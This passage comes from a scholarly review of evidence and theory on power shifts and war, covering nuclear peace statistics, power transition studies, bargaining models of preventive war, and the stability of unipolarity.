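Other pairs were at war in about 0.014% of observations. At that rate, the 805 observations of nuclear pairs would produce about 0.11 wars, so there would be a 90% chance of seeing none even if nuclear weapons had no effect. An empty cell also causes problems for the usual statistical methods, because the data place no limit on how large the effect could be. One common correction adds half a case to every cell. Beiser-McGrath shows that this reverses the result here, making nuclear pairs appear about four and a half times as warlike as the rest, although the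 table contains no war between them.

Comparing nuclear states with the average pair is also misleading. Most pairs, such as Tanzania and Turkey, have no reason to fight, while nuclear states tend to be large and to have serious rivals. If nuclear pairs would, without the bomb, have been 27 times as war-prone as the average pair, we should expect about three wars among them, and seeing none would be good evidence of a nuclear peace. A multiple that high is plausible for India and Pakistan but not for Britain and France. In Bailo and Goldsmith's data for 1954 to 2010, 25 of the 44 nuclear pairs had no conflict at any level. The zero in the table is also open to question, because the Kargil conflict passed the usual threshold for war of 1,000 battle deaths. Counting it would give nuclear pairs a rate of war about nine times that of other pairs.

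Bailo and Goldsmith tried to make fairer comparisons for India and Pakistan, China and India, and North Korea and the United States. For each pair, they combined data from other pairs of countries into an artificial pair that resembled the real one before it went nuclear, and compared the two afterwards. Only one of the three cases fitted the prediction that nuclear weapons increase conventional conflict.

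Some of the fighting between nuclear powers may also have shifted to proxy wars. In *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, Atwell and Logan (2026) found that pairs of nuclear-armed states are significantly more likely to fight indirectly. The Soviet Union armed North Vietnam against the United States, and the United States armed the rebels who fought Soviet troops in Afghanistan. Studies that count only direct clashes leave out such wars.

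### Why one Cold War proves little

Much of the case for a nuclear peace comes from a single rivalry. The United States and the Soviet Union were both nuclear powers for 42 years and never fought a full war, even as the Soviet Union declined. But even if the chance of such a war had been 2% each year, they would have had about a 43% chance of avoiding one for the whole period. No two European great powers fought each other between 1871 and 1914, and Kugler and Zagare add that people at the time could have credited alliances and the balance of power in the same way.

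The Cold War had other features that favoured peace. The rivals were far apart and had no serious dispute over each other's territory, and their leaders remembered the Second World War. Power transition theorists also point out that Soviet output stayed well short of parity with American output, so their theory would have predicted peace even without nuclear weapons.

A better test would be a case in which a dissatisfied nuclear power overtakes another nuclear power in overall strength. Kugler and Zagare wrote in 1990 that the period after an overtaking, which they considered very dangerous, had not yet occurred in the nuclear age. China is the first plausible case, but whether the overtaking has happened depends on how one measures power.

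## Tests of the parity claim since the 1980s

Organski and Kugler's table pointed to overtaking, not equality, as the danger. People who cite power transition theory often merge the claim that states of similar strength fight more often than unequal ones with the claim that the risk of war rises when one state passes the other. Two countries that stayed level for a century would test only the first claim. Since the 1980s researchers have tested both claims on many more cases and have also tried to measure dissatisfaction.

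### Equality without overtaking

Houweling and Siccama (1988), in *Power Transitions as a Cause of War*, repeated Organski and Kugler's test with different data and a procedure they thought more appropriate. They found a link between overtaking and war among all the major powers, whereas Organski and Kugler had found one only among the strongest contenders.

Their later article, *Escalation to world war* (Houweling and Siccama, 1992), divides the years from 1816 to 1975 into eight periods of roughly twenty years and treats every pair of major powers in each period as a case, for a total of 119. It measures power with an index built by Doran and Parsons and counts a pair as equal if the two states' scores differ by 20% or less.

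| Relation between the two major powers | No war | War | Share at war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal | 58 | 17 | 23% |
| Equal, neither overtaking | 14 | 4 | 22% |
| One overtaking the other | 14 | 12 | 46% |

Equal pairs fought no more often than unequal ones unless one state was overtaking the other. In the last two rows combined, 36% of the pairs went to war, against 23% of the unequal ones, but the whole difference comes from overtaking. A researcher who didn't separate those rows might conclude that equality itself is dangerous. The pattern is similar among the three or four strongest states, where eight of the 17 pairs with an overtaking fought, compared with three of the other 19. If the risk were constant within each period, the rates in the table would imply that pairs with an overtaking had about a 3% chance of war each year, and the rest about 1.3%.

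These figures are weaker evidence than they look. The 33 warring pairs come from only about ten wars. Houweling and Siccama also counted an overtaking whenever a state joined the major powers with a higher score than an existing member. China joined in 1950, after the communists won a civil war rather than after a burst of growth, yet they list China, Britain and the United States among the states that were both in a transition and at war between 1946 and 1965. They also count a war and an overtaking together if both fall in the same twenty-year period, even when the war came first.

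Stuart Bremer's *Dangerous Dyads* (1992) found that the size of the capability gap matters, but less than geography. Bremer examined pairs of states of every size in each year from 1816 to 1965, more than 200,000 observations, to find which conditions made a war more likely to begin. Pairs in which one side had an overwhelming advantage, more than ten to one on the CINC scale, fought less than others. Among the six dangerous conditions Bremer ranked, sharing a border came first and the absence of an overwhelming advantage came fifth.

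The two results are compatible. A gap of ten to one is common between a large country and a small one, but major powers are seldom that far apart. A very large gap may discourage war even if the difference between a gap of 10% and one of 40% matters little.

### Allies and the spread of small wars

Organski applied his theory only to the period after industrialisation began. Kim (1992), in *Power Transitions and Great Power War from Westphalia to Waterloo*, dropped that restriction by counting the support a state could expect from allies, which could change its strength in any century. Kim studied the great powers from 1648 to 1815 and measured each one's share of total army size, population and sea power. The main variable, r, is the weaker side's strength divided by the stronger side's, after adjusting for allies. Leaving out the other terms in the equation, Kim's estimate of the probability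 of war is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−3.139r))

The most unequal pair in the data had an r of about 0.15, which gives a 62% probability of war, while exact equality gives 96%. The increase matters more than either percentage, since neither means much without the rest of the equation. The odds of war rise about fourteenfold across that range, a far larger effect of equality than Houweling and Siccama's table suggests.

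Alliances may explain part of the difference. Governments look for allies when they expect to fight, so two coalitions may be evenly matched because a war is coming. Kim also split disputes between coalitions into pairs of states. The last period, from 1800 to 1815, has ten pairs, and Kim acknowledged that some states' decisions in them were not independent. Kim therefore treated the significance tests only as a guide to the relative strength of the associations.

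Kim and Morrow (1992), in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, also found that measures of a state's strength must include allied support. They noted that declining powers tend to seek allies, so the real transition may come after the rising state's own strength has passed its rival's. By this reasoning, comparing China and the United States without their allies would date the transition too early.

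Kim and Morrow rejected Organski's account of why transitions lead to great wars. They argued that a rising state that can see its power growing should press for changes as it grows, and that its rival should grant them step by step, so grievances would have no chance to pile up. Nor did they think overtaking had a special effect, because a predictable shift should affect a state's demands in the same way whether it leaves the state at 70%, 100% or 130% of its rival's strength. They also doubted that any government would start a war it expected to be long and bloody.

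Houweling and Siccama argue that transitions cause small wars, some of which become large when linked disputes draw in other powers. The First World War began with Austria's declaration of war on Serbia, and the Thirty Years' War with a revolt in Bohemia. They suggest that some small wars spread because power is widely dispersed, leaving no state strong enough to stop a fight between two others. In 1875 Britain and Russia warned Germany's chancellor, Bismarck, against expanding further at France's expense, and there was no war. In July 1914 Britain waited to see what would happen. Its share of the major powers' capabilities was by then lower than at any time since 1816.

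### The speed of growth

In Kim and Morrow's model, other things being equal, a rising state is usually less willing to fight the faster it is growing, because it gains more by waiting. The declining state has more reason to fight when its rival is growing faster. Their statistical tests on the great powers did not show that faster growth made war more likely.

This conflicts with Fogg's finding that faster shifts raise the risk. Part of that effect may come from the CINC index, which counts military spending and personnel. A country that calls up its reserves and doubles its arms budget because it expects a war will appear to be rising fast. Some of the rapid shifts in such data may therefore reflect preparations for wars that governments had already decided to fight.

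Both studies also use the growth that actually occurred, while a leader considering a preventive war acts on a forecast. *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* builds a statistical model of each state's future power and uses its predictions instead of observed changes. The results supported the idea that leaders fight to avoid facing a stronger enemy later. This seems a better test of the preventive motive, although a statistical forecast can differ from what a particular cabinet believed.

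Changes of trend may be more dangerous than fast growth itself. Charles Doran, who had helped build the index that Houweling and Siccama used, looked for "critical points" at which a state's relative power peaks, stops falling, or starts to rise or fall at a different pace. In the data on the strongest states that Houweling and Siccama report, war followed in 11 of the 20 cases with a critical point and in none of the 16 without one. This pattern makes sense if leaders plan by extending past trends and are badly shaken when a trend breaks. But turning points are much easier to find once later years are known, so leaders at the time may not have seen them. A great war can also cause a turning point.

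### Measuring dissatisfaction

Kim inferred dissatisfaction from alliances, assuming that a challenger wants similar things to the dominant power if their allies are largely the same, and is dissatisfied if their allies differ. Lemke and Werner (1996), in *Power Parity, Commitment to Change, and War*, used military build-ups instead. They reasoned that parity gives a state the opportunity to fight, and that an extraordinary build-up, larger than the dominant power's, shows that it is willing to. They found that the probability of war rose significantly when both conditions held.

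Researchers can record both measures before a war begins, but the build-up measure is still close to circular. A government that has decided on war will normally arm first, so a build-up can predict war without explaining why the government chose it. In studies that use CINC, a build-up also raises the state's measured power, which makes it hard to separate willingness from opportunity.

Researchers also have to decide whose dissatisfaction to measure. Steve Chan, a critic of power transition theory whose work H-Diplo/ISSF (2020) discussed in a roundtable, objects to the assumption that rising powers want to change the order and established powers want to keep it. A dominant power may want to rewrite rules that have begun to help its rival. Researchers who look for revisionism only among challengers will miss such cases.

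Lemke and Werner's other innovation was to look for power transitions outside the great powers. They treated the world as a set of regional hierarchies, each with its own dominant power, challengers and local order to fight over. They grouped states by estimating how far each could project force, reducing its power with distance and allowing for how many miles a day people could travel over the terrain. The travel figures came partly from old missionary records.

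*Regions of War and Peace* (Lemke 2002) extended the test to Africa, the Far East, the Middle East and South America. Parity and dissatisfaction were associated with war across these regions. The size of the effect varied, and Lemke thought this was probably because some regions had developed further than others. The results are important evidence for the theory because Organski had not designed it for these countries. Lemke's regional boundaries are debatable, however. Fogg points out that his method puts China and India in separate regions because of the Himalayas, yet they fought a war across those mountains in 1962.

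### Whether wars cause the transitions

Lebow and Valentino reject most of these findings. They conclude that power transitions are very rare, seldom result from different rates of economic growth, and have mostly been peaceful. They also think that transitions more often result from wars than cause them. The Soviet Union, for example, became the world's second power in 1945 largely because the war had ruined Germany and Japan and exhausted Britain.

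An article in Washington Monthly (2016) supports the same argument with Lebow's list of 94 wars since 1648 involving great or rising powers. Lebow classified each state as dominant, great, declining, rising or other. Wars between rising and dominant powers, which the theory predicts, were uncommon.

Researchers can use a list of wars to test whether most wars are power transition wars, but not whether a transition makes war more likely. For that, they also need the transitions and ordinary years that passed without war. Most drivers in a list of car crashes may be sober, even though drunk driving raises the risk of a crash. Likewise, the finding that most transitions were peaceful doesn't show whether transitions raise the risk of war. In Houweling and Siccama's data, 14 of the 26 pairs with an overtaking had no war, yet pairs with an overtaking were still about twice as likely to fight as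 pairs without one. The two sides also count different transitions, since Lebow and Valentino are interested in changes at the top of the international system, while Houweling and Siccama include any major power that passes another.

It is harder to tell whether the overtaking or the war came first. Germany had passed Britain on the Doran and Parsons index before 1914 and did so again before 1939, so those overtakings cannot have resulted from the wars that followed. The Phoenix factor also counts against Lebow and Valentino, because it implies that a war should change the ranking only until the losers recover. But these arguments do not answer the objection for every case in the table. A new study could resolve much of this by dating each overtaking and each war to the year and dropping the cases in which the war came first.

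### Where the cases come from

Douglas Gibler argued in 2017 that parity and conflict go together because both reflect when and where states developed. Neighbouring states often emerge at about the same time from the collapse of the same empire, so they have similar resources and levels of development. They are also likely to inherit badly drawn borders. Bolivia and Paraguay, for instance, both emerged from the Spanish empire in the early nineteenth century without an agreed border in the Chaco, and they went to war over it in 1932. In Gibler's tests, parity no longer predicted conflict once he accounted for the conditions in which each pair of states had entered the international system.

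Gibler's argument is a serious problem for the claim that equality causes war, and it may also explain some of the regional differences Lemke found. It has less force against the claim about overtaking. The circumstances in which two states were founded do not change, so they cannot easily explain why the states were at peace for fifty years and then fought as one passed the other.

Ma and Kang (2024), in *Beyond Power Transitions*, object that the theory generalises from Europe. They find that internal challenges set off almost every change of regime in East Asia before the twentieth century, and that even the exceptions looked very different from what the theory predicts. The Manchus, for example, had only a small fraction of China's population when they took Beijing in 1644, and a Chinese rebel army had already overthrown the Ming government there. Ma and Kang add that the region was stable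 for long periods despite enormous differences in power, because its countries shared an understanding of their relative status.

Anyone who accepts Kim's work, which finds support for power transition theory in Europe in 1648, must also explain Asia in 1644. They cannot reply, as Organski could have, that the theory was never about pre-industrial Asia. A stronger reply is that preponderance theorists would expect long stability under a huge Chinese advantage, with or without shared ideas about status. Ma also argues that the danger of a power transition causing war between the United States and China is lower than people often recognise. The history offers only limited support for this, because the two countries have no agreed ranking like the one Ma and Kang credit with keeping the peace.

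### How much depends on the measure

Houweling and Siccama had changed the measure of power, the method and the list of major powers together, so it was unclear which change had produced their stronger result. De Soysa, Oneal and Park (1997), in *Testing Power-Transition Theory Using Alternative Measures of National Capabilities*, reran the analysis with CINC and with GDP and varied the list of major powers. They still found substantial support for the theory, but its strength depended heavily on both choices. This is not surprising, because there are so few wars in the data. If an index dates an overtaking to 1922 instead of 1912, the overtaking no longer precedes the First World War, and several warring pairs may be classified differently.

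This flexibility makes it easy to protect a theory from bad results. DiCicco and Levy (1999), in *Power Shifts and Problem Shifts*, used the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos's standards to judge whether power transition theorists had done so. For Lakatos, a research programme is progressing if its revisions predict new facts, and degenerating if they only explain away failures. DiCicco and Levy thought the power transition programme had generally progressed, and they praised Lemke's regional hierarchies. But they saw signs of degeneration in its treatment of when wars happen, who starts them and why. Organski expected the challenger to attack while it was still weaker, but Kugler and Zagare later worried most about the years just after an overtaking. Lemke held that the rising state usually provokes the war even if it does not declare it, whereas Fogg found that it usually does not provoke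 the war.

A theory that is vague about when wars start and who is to blame can still be right that transitions are dangerous, but it gives a government little help in judging when war is likely or which side to restrain. The evidence that very unequal states seldom fight is fairly strong, although Gibler's argument leaves the reason in doubt. Among major powers, the evidence that overtaking is dangerous is stronger than the evidence that equality is, and the evidence on whether speed matters is mixed. The finding on overtaking may not apply to nuclear powers. Houweling and Siccama list six cases of a leading state that went through a transition without fighting, and note that three of these, the United States, the Soviet Union and China between 1966 and 1975, were in relationships of nuclear deterrence.

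## Why a declining power may attack first, 1987 to 2006

Organski expected the rising state to start the war, although a declining one has more reason to hurry. But war is destructive, and it isn't obvious why the two sides could not agree on a less destructive settlement. Between 1987 and 2006, political scientists worked out when a declining state would want to fight and why a bargain might fail to stop it. Their answer depends much more on how much the two sides expect the capability gap to change than on how large it is today.

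In his 1987 article, Levy argued that fear of decline makes war attractive only if leaders think they can win now with acceptable losses. This explains why weak states seldom start preventive wars. A state with an enormous lead also has little reason to start one, because the danger is still remote. The motive should be strongest for a state that is still ahead but doubts it will stay ahead for long. Levy added that much depends on how willing the leaders are to take risks, how much influence the generals have, and how secure the government is at home.

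Experiments in psychology gave Levy a reason to doubt Organski's view that the rising state attacks. Most people prefer a certain $100 to a gamble that wins $125 on average, but they also prefer a gamble that loses $125 on average to a certain loss of $100. A rising state expects a near-certain gain, so it should avoid a risky war, while a declining state faces a near-certain loss and may gamble on one. Japan's decision to attack the United States in 1941 fits this pattern, though cabinets may not behave like volunteers in a laboratory.

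The way a war breaks out may not reveal which side wanted it. In 1914 Germany's leaders feared Russia's growing strength, but the chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, insisted on letting Russia mobilise first. He worried about British opinion and thought the German Social Democrats would vote money only for a defensive war. A data set that records who moved first cannot capture such motives.

The historian A. J. P. Taylor claimed that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war. Levy treated the preventive motive as one cause among several, and in a later essay could think of no case in which it had been enough to cause war by itself.

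### The bargaining range

Both sides in a war would have done better to agree to the final settlement at the start, without fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argued that most theories of war overlook this. A theory has to explain both why a state might gain from fighting and why the two sides missed a deal that both would have preferred.

Suppose states A and B dispute a prize worth 1, and x is the share that goes to A. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability p, and the war costs A an amount a and B an amount b. War is then worth p − a to A and 1 − p − b to B. A prefers a deal to war if x is more than p − a. B keeps 1 − x, so it prefers the deal if x is less than p + b. Both prefer peace whenever

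p − a < x < p + b

This interval is the bargaining range. Its width is a + b, so it exists as long as war costs anything. In Fearon's example, two people can divide $100 by agreement, or each can pay $20 for an even chance of winning all of it. Fighting is worth $30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30.

The balance of power determines which deals both sides prefer to war, but not whether such deals exist. If A becomes stronger, its probability of winning, p, rises and it gets a larger share, but there is still a deal that both prefer to war. By this reasoning, neither parity nor a capability gap of any size explains war by itself.

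The result assumes that leaders don't enjoy gambling and that they can divide the prize. Fearon thought that states could divide most things, if necessary by adding money or linking one issue to another. The United States bought Louisiana and Alaska, and in 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. Powell argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that even if two states cannot divide a prize, they could draw lots for it, with the same odds as war would give them and none of the damage. But the loser might fight anyway.

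That leaves two main reasons why rational governments might fail to reach a deal. One is private information, since a state may hide its strength or exaggerate its resolve to get better terms. The other is a commitment problem, in which both sides know which deals are better than war but one of them will later have reason to break any such deal.

### The promise a rising state cannot make

A power shift can create a commitment problem even when neither side is mistaken. The following model uses Fearon's argument and Powell's way of counting the costs of war.

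A rising state and a declining state share benefits worth 1 each year. Both value next year's benefits at δ times this year's, where δ is between 0 and 1, so an endless stream of benefits worth 1 a year is worth 1/(1 − δ) today. War destroys a share d of all benefits from then on, and the winner keeps the rest for good. The rising state would win a war this year with probability p₁ and a war in any later year with probability p₂.

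If the declining state attacks now, it can expect

(1 − p₁)(1 − d) / (1 − δ)

The rising state would like to buy it off. The most it can give up this year is everything, which is worth 1. But from next year it could get p₂(1 − d)/(1 − δ) by fighting, and it won't settle for less, whatever it has promised. The best peace the declining state can count on is therefore worth

1 + δ[1 − p₂(1 − d)] / (1 − δ)

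No promise can hold the declining state back if fighting is worth more than this. Multiplying both expressions by 1 − δ and rearranging gives the condition for preventive war:

δp₂ − p₁ > d / (1 − d)

The left side is the power shift, discounted slightly because it lies in the future, and the right side is what war destroys relative to what survives.

Suppose δ is 0.9 and d is 0.2. The whole stream of benefits is then worth 10, and the right side is 0.25. If the rising state's chance of winning jumps from 0.30 to 0.65, the left side is 0.9 × 0.65 − 0.30 = 0.285, which is more than 0.25, so war follows. The table shows what war and peace are worth to the declining state in this case and several others. Where the gap is fixed, the other state would also reject any deal that gave it less than fighting this year, which slightly lowers the value of the best peace.

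| Other state's chance of winning | Fighting now | Best credible peace | Can a deal prevent war? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 0.05 | 7.60 | 9.60 | Yes |
| Stays at 0.30 | 5.60 | 7.60 | Yes |
| Stays at 0.65 | 2.80 | 4.80 | Yes |
| 0.30, then 0.475, then 0.65 | 5.60 | 5.79 | Yes |
| 0.30, then 0.65 | 5.60 | 5.32 | No |
| 0.05, then 0.45 | 7.60 | 6.76 | No |

With a fixed gap, peace is always worth 2.00 more than war, the amount the war would destroy. The left side of the condition can't be positive when p₂ equals p₁, so a fixed gap of any size gives no preventive motive.

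When the rise from 0.30 to 0.65 takes two equal steps, the rising state can give up everything for two years instead of one before it becomes too strong for larger promises to be credible. That raises the value of peace from 5.32 to 5.79, just above the value of war. In the last row, a state provokes a preventive war even though it is never expected to equal its rival. Parity has no special importance in this model, as Kim and Morrow also concluded.

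If war would destroy half of all benefits, the right side of the condition is 1, and no power shift is large enough to exceed it. This supports the deterrence theorists' view that a declining nuclear power has little reason to attack another that can retaliate.

The condition favors peace because it assumes that the rising state later takes only what it could get by fighting. In Fearon's version, the rising state makes the demands and asks for as much as it can without provoking a war. Peace after the sudden jump is then worth only 3.52 to the declining state. Even the two-step rise leads to war, because waiting is worth at most 4.78. A gradual shift therefore makes a peaceful deal possible but doesn't guarantee that the rising state will offer it.

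Fearon stressed that the declining state in this account fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it does not fear an attack. He gave the example of Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990. Even if Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but controlling so much oil would have given it great leverage over American policy.

A rising state may therefore benefit from giving away some of its new strength. Fearon interprets the old European practice of "compensation" this way. A state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too, which reduced their reason to attack it.

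### Powell's general condition

Powell showed that the same problem arises in coups, civil wars and other disputes in which one side can use force to secure a share of the benefits. Let B be the value of all the benefits from now on, and let M₁(t) and M₂(t) be what the rising and declining sides could each secure by force at time t. Bargaining breaks down if

δM₁(t + 1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

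The left side is the growth in what the rising state can secure, and the right side is the value the two states save by not fighting. In the sudden-jump example, the rising state can secure 2.40 now and 5.20 next year, and the declining state can secure 5.60 now. The left side is then 0.9 × 5.20 − 2.40 = 2.28, which is more than the 2.00 war would waste. In the two-step case, the left side is about 1 at each step, so peace is possible.

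The general condition also covers some preemptive wars. Suppose a state's chance of winning is higher by f if it strikes first and lower by f if its enemy does. A state that keeps talking gives its enemy the chance to strike first, which amounts to a sudden power shift of 2f. For patient states, no peace is stable if 2f exceeds d/(1 − d), the same limit as before. With d at 0.2, 2f exceeds this limit if a state wins 65% of the time when it strikes first and 35% when its enemy does. Fearon doubted that an advantage this large was the main cause of war in 1914, because the same governments had lived at peace with the same weapons until that July.

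A concession can shift power as well. In 1939 the Soviet Union wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland to help defend Leningrad. Finland refused, partly because it feared Stalin would use them to press for more, and the Soviet Union invaded. In a later model, Fearon found that two states can trade land peacefully if each small transfer changes the military balance only a little. Peaceful trades are harder when the land includes a mountain pass or a river line, because a small transfer may greatly improve one side's chances of winning a war.

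Powell also describes a reason to attack that requires no power shift. If two states must arm heavily forever to deter each other, a war that removes the threat may look cheaper than the arms. If both states are patient and attacking brings no advantage, at least one would rather fight when their combined military spending takes a larger share of resources than war would destroy. When Eisenhower raised the question of preventive war in 1953, he expected deterrence to work but worried that paying for it indefinitely might drive the country to war or into some form of dictatorship. This qualifies the result for fixed gaps, because a stable rivalry can still be dangerous if it costs too much to maintain.

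### Slow shifts and delayed wars

Krainin (2015) showed that relatively slow shifts in power can also cause preventive war if they continue for long enough, and that the war may come only after some delay. Powell's condition might seem to apply only to sudden shifts because it compares one period with the next.

The model above can show how this works. If the rising state's chance of winning will be pₙ after n years, the declining state can receive everything for at most n years before it has to accept a much smaller share. No promise can hold it back if, for some n,

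δⁿpₙ − p₁ > d / (1 − d)

Suppose leaders are very patient, with δ at 0.99, and the rising state's chance of winning climbs from 0.30 to 0.80 by 0.05 a year. No single year's change comes close to the limit of 0.25, but after six years the left side is 0.265. The total stream of benefits has a present value of 100. The declining state can expect 56 of that from an immediate war but only about 42 from the best credible peace, so it should fight at once.

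Speed mattered in the earlier example because the leaders were less patient. If δ is above about 0.92, the rise from 0.30 to 0.65 leads to war even when it is spread over two steps. In this model, spreading a shift over more years reduces the danger only because leaders care less about later losses.

Real governments gain more from a slow shift than governments in the model do, because they can use the extra years to find allies, build up their forces or revive the economy. Levy notes in a later essay that a rapid shift leaves less time for all of these, and suggests that leaders who don't know how far a rival will rise may judge by how fast it is rising. For both reasons, a fast shift is probably more dangerous than a slow one of the same size, although a slow one is not necessarily safe.

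Delay is easiest to see when the shift is some years off. Suppose both states know that the jump from 0.30 to 0.65 will come in year eleven, with δ back at 0.9. War in the first year would waste benefits that they could share for nearly a decade, so they keep the peace and then fight in year ten. Such a war would be hard to find in statistical studies of growth, because the growth that caused it would not have happened yet. Germany's position in 1914 was similar, because its generals worried about what Russia and France could do by 1917.

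### Dominant states in decline

In *The Origins of Major War* (2000), Copeland argues that the states that start major wars are typically dominant military powers that expect to lose their lead. This contradicts theories that blame rising states, although part of the disagreement is about which rivalry to look at. In 1914 Germany was a rising challenger to Britain in industry and sea power, but it was also the strongest land power in Europe and expected Russia to overtake it. The First World War can therefore fit both Copeland's theory and that of Organski's followers, who blame rising challengers.

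Copeland also argues that the same power shift is more likely to lead to a preventive war when there are only two great powers than when there are several. As Levy explains, a state that attacks a rising rival also weakens itself, which is dangerous if other great powers are waiting to take advantage. A declining state also has a better chance of finding allies against the riser when there are several great powers.

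The early Cold War is a difficult case for this argument, because there were only two superpowers and the United States still did not attack. Copeland's emphasis on decline helps explain why American officials seriously discussed preventive war, but it is less helpful in explaining why they decided against it.

Lee (2006), in *When Are Power Shifts Dangerous?*, examined twelve power shifts among great powers between 1860 and 1945 to see why some lead to war and others pass peacefully. Lee argues that the declining state's military strategy determines the outcome. If it plans to win by rapid manoeuvre, war is likely, but if it expects to wear its enemy down slowly, the shift will pass peacefully. In the model, a plan for a quick victory lowers the d that leaders expect, even if the war turns out to be long and ruinous.

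### Britain and Germany in the 1930s

Powell used the approach to the Second World War in Europe to argue that private information cannot explain every war. In the usual private-information models, a state offers too little because it doesn't know how much its rival is prepared to fight for. As it learns more, it should get better at finding an acceptable offer, but Britain found this harder as it learned more about Germany.

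British officials were at first unsure how much Hitler wanted. After Germany annexed Austria in 1938, Alexander Cadogan, the senior official at the Foreign Office, thought this might be only the first step in an expansion eastwards. Britain and France made larger and larger concessions in the hope of satisfying Germany. After Hitler occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia in March 1939, the British became more confident that they knew what he wanted. This better information made war more likely, because they were unwilling to give it to him. A few days before the war, the Foreign Secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that if Hitler really meant to annex land in the East, "I don't see any way of accommodating him."

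Germany may have been the misinformed side. Hitler ordered an attack on Poland for 26 August 1939, then cancelled it within hours after learning that Britain had ratified its alliance with Poland and that Italy was not ready to fight. On 31 August he still expected Britain and France not to strike. Powell accepts that Hitler probably would not have forced the crisis that year if he had known Britain would stand firm, but thinks his misjudgment affected only the timing. By the summer of 1940, Britain had repeatedly refused to come to terms, and Hitler ordered an air offensive and plans for an invasion anyway.

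Power shifts played a part. Czechoslovakia was a source of military strength, so each concession there left Germany better able to demand the next. Hitler was also thinking about decline. In November 1937 he told his senior commanders that Germany's relative strength would peak between 1943 and 1945, and that he meant to take more territory by then at the latest.

Powell argues convincingly that better information would not have prevented the war for long, but less convincingly that a commitment problem caused it. A leader who liked taking risks and wanted far more than his neighbours could accept might have left much the same record. Fearon mentions Hitler as a possible exception to the assumption that leaders dislike gambling with the survival of their states.

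Britain and France did not fight a preventive war in March 1936, when Germany sent troops into the demilitarised Rhineland, although German rearmament was still far from complete. If they expected to face a much stronger Germany later, this was the time to fight. Levy explains British restraint partly by the belief that Germany's gains would be temporary, so appeasement might buy time for Britain to rearm. The political scientist Scott Silverstone argues that British leaders also doubted military action would solve their security problem and feared it would produce an unstable peace. The model leaves out both considerations because it assumes that the power shift is permanent and that the winner of a war settles everything.

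### How much depends on the assumptions

The model treats each state as a single decision-maker, but the people who choose war may not share its losses and gains with everyone else. Powell shows that this can produce a war that neither state as a whole would want. Suppose a leader enjoys all of a state's benefits while in office and none afterward. The state has a 60% chance of winning a war that would destroy a fifth of the benefits, and its rival would give up as much as 68% of the benefits to avoid fighting. If the leader has a 30% chance of staying in office after a deal and a 90% chance after a victory, the best deal is worth 0.68 × 0.3 = 0.20 to the leader, while war is worth 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.43.

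Domestic politics can also favour peace. A leader who starts a preventive war is held responsible for it, but can leave the consequences of doing nothing to a successor. Levy thinks this may be especially true of elected leaders, who tend to have shorter time horizons. In Germany, Chancellor Bismarck blocked several of his generals' proposals for preventive war, which he compared to "suicide for fear of death". After he left office in 1890, the army gradually gained influence. Its demands for war failed in 1905, 1909 and 1912, but had become much stronger by 1914.

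The assumption that both sides know the odds also matters. In the example with the sudden jump, suppose the declining state isn't sure that its rival will become stronger. If it thinks the chance of the jump is q, and that the odds will otherwise stay at 0.30, the best credible peace is worth 7.84 − 2.52q. War is worth 5.60, so the declining state should attack only if q is above about 0.89. Few long-range forecasts of national power deserve that much confidence. A small error in estimating the war's damage matters too. If leaders expect the war to destroy a fifth of all benefits and it actually destroys a quarter, the limit rises from 0.25 to 0.33 and the attack is a mistake.

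A preventive war must also produce a lasting result. Organski and Kugler found that defeated great powers usually recovered within 15 to 20 years. Suppose, in the same example, that the damage is eventually repaired and the two states return to where peace would have left them. The declining state then gains from the war only if this takes at least ten years. Even if it takes 15, war is worth 4.45 over that period and peace 4.33, so most of the original advantage is gone. *Putin's Preventive War*, an article that applies the same logic to Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, lists Israel's 1956 attack on Egypt among the notable preventive wars since 1945. Israel wanted to act before Egypt had absorbed a large new supply of arms. It won, but it was at war with Egypt again eleven years later.

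## Whether unequal but stable power keeps the peace

A capability gap that never changes gives neither side a motive for preventive war, however wide it is. The closest thing to a test of that idea began in 1991, when the Soviet Union broke up and left the United States without an equal. Political scientists call a system with only one great power unipolar. It differs from an empire because other states remain independent and the dominant power can't control everything they do.

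The American military lead was very large. Monteiro (2011) writes in *Unrest Assured* that the United States accounted for close to half of the world's military spending and had a navy superior to all others combined. Its military research budget alone was 80% of China's whole defence budget. Brooks and Wohlforth (2002) write in *American Primacy in Perspective* that the United States spent more on military research than Germany or Britain spent on its entire defence, at a time when defence took only about 3.5% of American GDP.

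### A lead too large to contest

In the 1990s most scholars expected American predominance to be brief. Waltz, for example, thought that other great powers would soon emerge and restore a balance. But Wohlforth (1999) argued in *The Stability of a Unipolar World* that American predominance was durable and peaceful. He reasoned that there had been two superpowers in 1990 and that one had since gone without a new one appearing, which left only the United States. He expected no state to match it in any of the underlying elements of power for many decades.

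He argues that no other major power could adopt a policy that depended on beating the United States in a war or a long contest, so nobody would fight over who leads the system. The other major powers would also compete less with one another, because the United States had the means and motive to protect them. They could join the American side with little sacrifice, whereas opposing it would be ruinous. Finally, in his view, a wide gap makes miscalculation much less likely, since there is little doubt about who will win once the United States has taken a side. This is close to Blainey's view that wars come from disagreement about relative strength.

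But even when it is clear which state would win a war, it may be unclear whether that state would fight. In August 1990 Saddam Hussein invaded Kuwait believing that the United States would not oppose him. The gap in strength was obvious, but he misjudged American resolve, and at first even American leaders were unsure whether to intervene. A lopsided distribution of power does not remove that kind of uncertainty and may add to it, because a state with no serious rival can choose which quarrels to join.

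Wohlforth thought his argument applied less strongly to regional powers and to weak states without close ties to the United States, and he did not claim that all wars would end.

### Wars against states without a protector

Monteiro built his theory on those exceptions. He agreed that war between great powers is impossible when there is only one, but thought that having only one also exposes weak states. During the Cold War, a weak state threatened by one superpower could look to the other for help, and the danger of a clash made both superpowers more careful. Under unipolarity, a weak state has no such sponsor. After Iraq's defeat in 1991, its foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, complained, "We don't have a patron anymore." In 1999, Serbia hoped that Russia would make NATO stop its bombing over Kosovo, but Russia ended up pressing Serbia to accept NATO's terms.

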